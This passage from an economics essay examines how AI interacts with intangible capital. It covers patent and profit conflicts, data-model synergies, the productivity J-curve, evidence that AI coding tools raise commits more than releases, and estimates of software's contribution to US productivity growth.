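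High fees could also reduce competition. A flat fee for a large collection would add to the fixed cost of training, which is hardest to cover for new companies with few users. Fees that rise with a developer's revenue would avoid much of this problem.

### Conflict over who keeps the profits

Schwartz argues that Haskel and Westlake neglect conflict between firms over profits. They say spillovers discourage investment because knowledge escapes too easily. He says knowledge earns a profit only when a property right keeps others from using it, so the most profitable firms work hard to stop it escaping. He cites a report that Apple and Google each spent more on lawsuits in 2011 than on developing products. Large firms also pay small ones to do research and then file the patents themselves.

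His earlier review of *Restarting the Future*, *Noli Me Tangere* (American Affairs, 2022), adds the example of the dispute over CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Two research institutions made the central discovery at about the same time, then fought over the patents for years. According to the review, this delayed use of the technology and left companies licensed by the losing side unsure whether they could keep using it.

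Schwartz's examples are more persuasive than his figures on profits. In his data, 30 companies rich in intellectual property took 11.4% of the profits of profitable listed US firms between 1992 and 2018, while 27 car and oil companies took 16.3% between 1950 and 1980. Fewer firms were listed in the earlier period, so the shares are not strictly comparable, but they do not show that intangibles made profits more concentrated.

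AI fits his account only in part. Frontier developers seem to rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents, and their followers lag by a few months, which suggests that the developers have not managed to suppress them. His point about buyouts fits better. He notes that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have bought more than 500 start-ups since 1998, and Google's deal with Character.AI had a similar effect without a full purchase.

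Haskel and Westlake have part of an answer. *Restarting the Future* lists restricting wasteful lobbying among the tasks of good institutions, and Westlake recognises in his remarks on copyright that each side would set the terms to suit itself. They can also explain the harm a bad rule would do, since there would be fewer new works if rights were too weak and fewer useful combinations if they were too strong.

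It deals less with who writes the rule. An AI developer gains from weak rights over the books it trains on and from strong protection against anyone who distils its model. The developer therefore has an interest in taking opposite sides on whether people should pay to use someone else's work. Schwartz would expect the law to favour whichever side has more power. A copyright exchange would have the same problem, because somebody has to decide who sits on its board.

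## Synergies: what models and data need around them

Copyright matters so much to AI developers because a model and a body of text are worth more together than apart. Two assets A and B have a synergy if

V(A and B together) > V(A) + V(B)

where V is value. Suppose that a hospital's archive of scans is worth 2 by itself and a general image model is worth 10, but the same model with further training on the archive is worth 20. The synergy is then 8.

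The inequality doesn't determine who gets the 8. If several developers have equally good models, they will bid against each other for the archive until the hospital gets nearly all of the 8. If there is one good model and many similar archives, the developer gets most of it. The owner of the scarcer asset therefore gains more from the synergy. One company does not have to own both assets, as long as their owners can agree on terms.

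### Owning the other assets or renting them

An AI developer has to combine a model with private data, skilled staff, computing power and access to customers. An incumbent that already owns several of these can add the rest cheaply. For example, Microsoft added its Copilot AI features to its personal office subscription in January 2025. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reports that the subscription cost $70 a year and the AI features cost $30 more. Microsoft's subscribers already kept their documents in its software, so it could reach all of them with an update. A start-up with an equally good assistant would have had to win each customer separately.

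Yet Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so even this incumbent needed a partner. Anthropic relies on partners for more, renting most of its computing power and selling its models partly through cloud companies' platforms. It still overtook OpenAI in revenue without a cloud business or an office suite of its own. But renting computing power is expensive, as Anthropic's third-quarter loss showed, and some of its suppliers, including Google, also develop rival models.

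Partnerships seem to work best for assets that a contract can describe, such as chip time or a place in a cloud company's catalogue. They work less well for know-how, which a developer usually has to get by hiring people, and for private data that the owner is afraid to share. Incumbents have the largest advantage when the asset their rivals lack is both scarce and hard to describe in a contract. Computing power has so far been scarce but easy to contract for, which may be why independent developers have kept up.

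### Joining data

Data can be hard to combine even when the computing is easy. Westlake's example comes from social research, not AI. UK tax records show what people earn, and education records show what they studied and their grades. Researchers need both to work out which degrees lead to high incomes, but the government keeps them in different places. Administrative Data Research UK, a programme that Westlake's council funds, works with the government to link the two sets of records.

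Westlake told Works in Progress that most of the work of joining government datasets is "emotional labour" rather than technical work. Somebody has to convince the officials responsible for each dataset that neither they nor their minister will get into trouble. Once the officials agree, researchers can use the joined data repeatedly.

Suppose winning consent costs 100, and each study costs another 5 and is worth 20. A single study would lose 85, but seven would more than cover the cost. No single researcher has a reason to pay for winning consent. Westlake added that researchers have a strong incentive to get their own private data and publish as many papers from it as they can, and little incentive to share it. His council spends almost a third of its budget on data infrastructure. Even so, he wrote in *Promoting economic growth* that the UK was still waiting for a dataset linking employers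 to their employees, which many other countries have.

One of the podcast's interviewers described doctors who waste hours making new lists because people believe the rules forbid joining the underlying records, even though a doctor may read one record and type it into another. Companies that want to give an AI system access to their records probably face the same belief, which a better model would not change.

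Bontadini, Haskel and colleagues estimate from a survey of around 400 UK firms that investment in data is about 10% of the market sector's output, against about 4% for software. They also cite evidence that data overlap with other intangibles, which suggests that firms use data to produce things like designs and marketing. It is less clear how the value of data grows as a firm adds more. In the slides *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles*, Coyle (2026) gives diminishing returns as the usual assumption but asks whether returns might increase when the new data come from a distant subject.

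The council is also funding METIUS, a project led by Queen's University Belfast that will combine AI with human expertise to summarise research for policymakers. The funding is £11.5 million over five years from October 2025, according to *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, published by UKRI, the council's parent body. Westlake says there that AI has "enormous potential" to turn a mass of diffuse research into useful summaries. This is a funder's hope for a new project, and it is not yet known whether policymakers will use the summaries.

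### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts AI pays for much more than the software. The costs Coyle lists include preparing data, training staff, redesigning business processes and running the old and new systems side by side. The national accounts miss much of this investment, which produces a pattern that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the productivity J-curve.

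A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to reorganise the firm around AI.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Value of new organisation | Measured output per worker | Full output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
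| 3 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year because statisticians count the goods but not the new organisation. In the third year the ten workers return, and the better organisation lets the firm make 104 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although it is only 4% above its first-year level. Statisticians also attribute that 4% to greater efficiency, the last term in the growth equation above, although it is the return on an asset the firm paid for. Productivity therefore looks too low while the firm is building the new organisation and too high once the firm is using it.

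The distortion comes from changes in the hidden investment. If the firm had ten workers on reorganisation every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its measured growth rate would be about right.

Brynjolfsson believes the United States has reached the later stage. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a reason for doubt. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of efficiency, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07%.

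If firms were now collecting the returns on hidden investment, measured efficiency should be rising quickly, so this figure counts against Brynjolfsson's reading. It does not refute the J-curve itself, because efficiency would also look low if firms were still reorganising. A weakness of the theory is that it can fit both a boom and a slump unless somebody measures the hidden investment directly. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) try to do so in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, using workers' job descriptions. They trace firms' productivity gains from AI to organisation capital, which is lasting, firm-specific knowledge that staff acquire by doing the work.

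The dip may also be shallower than with earlier technologies. Steam power needed new railway lines and ports, whereas Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI often arrives as an update to software firms already run on hardware they already own. They cite a survey in which 78% of organisations reported using AI in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. However, such surveys record only whether an organisation uses AI at all, and installing an update does not change how jobs are designed.

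### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programming is a good place to look for missing complements because AI has a large effect on it and software passes through stages that researchers can count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately.

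They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits, the sets of changes developers record as they work, rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what to include and prepare the release. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Their model has several stages, but a single stage with equal weights shows the effect:

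output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

| Code | Human work at later stages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

In this example, extra code can raise output by at most 26% if the human work stays the same. Once code is plentiful, doubling the human work doubles output.

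The results are good evidence of a bottleneck after the code is written, but weaker evidence that firms have failed to invest in the right intangibles, because Demirer and colleagues did not measure reorganisation. A firm might ease the bottleneck with better testing and review procedures, which would be an investment in intangible capital, or it might just need more reviewers. A better model could also do some of the reviewing itself. The counts are also a poor measure of quality, since a release may contain more improvements than it used to.

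Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use, so productivity gains there would not show up.

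### Software and US growth

Bontadini and colleagues are more optimistic about the whole economy. They divide it into an upstream sector, which produces intangibles such as software, and a downstream sector, which uses them to make other goods and services. AI can raise productivity in two ways:

contribution = (upstream share of output × upstream efficiency growth) + (software's share of income × growth of software capital per hour worked)

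They call the first term the production effect and the second the use effect. The upstream sector also uses its own software, so AI can make it cheaper to produce more software. In their forecasts, AI can also lower the cost of producing other intangibles, such as research, design and marketing. They therefore call AI an "innovation in the method of innovation".

A technology's effect on productivity growth depends as much on its share of the economy as on how fast it improves. Steam engines improved quickly, but between 1760 and 1800 the industry was so small that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. US software industries already produce about 6% of business output. Their efficiency grew by 5.6% a year between 2017 and 2024, so the production effect was nearly 0.4 points a year. The use effect was about 0.7 points a year.

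Together, the two effects account for half of the 2% annual growth in US productivity in that period. They also account for half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–2017, as software's contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.0 points. Both findings also appear in the version published in 2026.

These figures are for all software, which Bontadini and colleagues take as a reflection of AI. Much of it was ordinary business software, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Software was already contributing 0.4 points before 2017, so even if AI caused all of the later increase, it would explain 0.6 points out of 2.0, or 30% of growth rather than half. Bontadini and colleagues accept that further research is needed to show whether advances in AI caused the acceleration.

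The same assumption affects their forecasts, which use a simple formula for the long run:

extra growth = upstream advantage × (upstream share of output + intangibles' share of income ÷ labour's share of income)

The upstream advantage is how much more AI raises efficiency growth upstream than in the rest of the economy. The calculation for the United States uses an advantage of 2.5 percentage points, 15% for each of the first two shares and 60% for labour's share. That gives 2.5 × (0.15 + 0.15/0.6), or 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, an advantage of 1 point and 10% for each of the first two shares give about 0.3 points a year.

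The 2.5 figure comes from software. Efficiency in US software industries grew 2.1 points faster than in business as a whole before 2017 and 4.7 points faster afterwards, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. They then apply it to all intangibles, partly because the relative prices of intangibles have fallen at a similar rate. If the advantage were 1 point, the US forecast would drop to 0.4. But they leave out robots and any scientific breakthroughs, so the forecast could be too low. The formula does not give a date by which the extra growth would arrive.

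*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from April by the same four economists, addresses some of these problems. It counts trained models as part of AI capital, which fills a gap in the 2021 model of AI as hardware, software and databases. It also adds organisational capital to the downstream sector, so that cheaper AI raises output there only gradually, as firms reorganise.

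They suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and how fast the cost of using that capital falls. Both are hard to measure. When a firm rents AI through a cloud subscription, its accounts may record a running cost even though the firm is using capital. A few frontier developers also do most of the investing, so national totals may reflect those developers more than the firms that use their models. Their price index for AI suggests that AI use will spread widely, but their other estimates are consistent with too little investment in organisation so far. Such underinvestment would fit the gap Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases.

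### Can AI record what staff know?

Coyle asks whether generative AI will change the intangibles around a model, which the discussion so far has taken as given. She divides intangibles into knowledge capital and organisational capital. Knowledge capital is what a firm has written down and can sell, such as data, brands and standard software. Organisational capital, which includes management skills and relationships with suppliers, is tacit and specific to the firm. Her example is the computer maker Dell, where an executive described the company's supply chain as its key intangible asset.

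Generative AI may capture some of this tacit knowledge. For example, a company could train a model on thousands of conversations between its best sales staff and difficult customers. New employees could then use some of their colleagues' skill without years of practice, and the company would keep it when those colleagues left. Coyle thinks custom software and the development of professional services might move towards knowledge capital in this way. But assets could also move in the other direction, for example when a firm uses AI to tailor a standard design to each customer.

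If she is right, the four properties of know-how would change. Know-how would scale better, and a failed firm might be able to sell it, so less of the cost would be sunk. It would also be easier to steal or copy, a risk Crouzet and colleagues associate with writing knowledge down. Staff might be reluctant to help, since their employer would need them less, and getting their consent could be as slow as getting consent from Westlake's officials.

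However, a model can learn patterns that neither its makers nor the sales staff could explain, so the firm would own a file that it could copy but not easily correct when customers or products changed. It would still need experienced people to notice errors and supply new examples. Coyle cites economists who expect AI to give head offices more power because it records knowledge that used to be dispersed among employees. Coyle also cites others who emphasise that much of what a model learns stays tacit, which may favour decentralisation.

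Coyle raises the question in her slides but does not measure how much knowledge has moved. The closest evidence is from Babina and colleagues, who find that AI investment creates new knowledge specific to each firm. So for now, AI may be adding to organisational capital faster than it turns the existing stock into something firms can sell.
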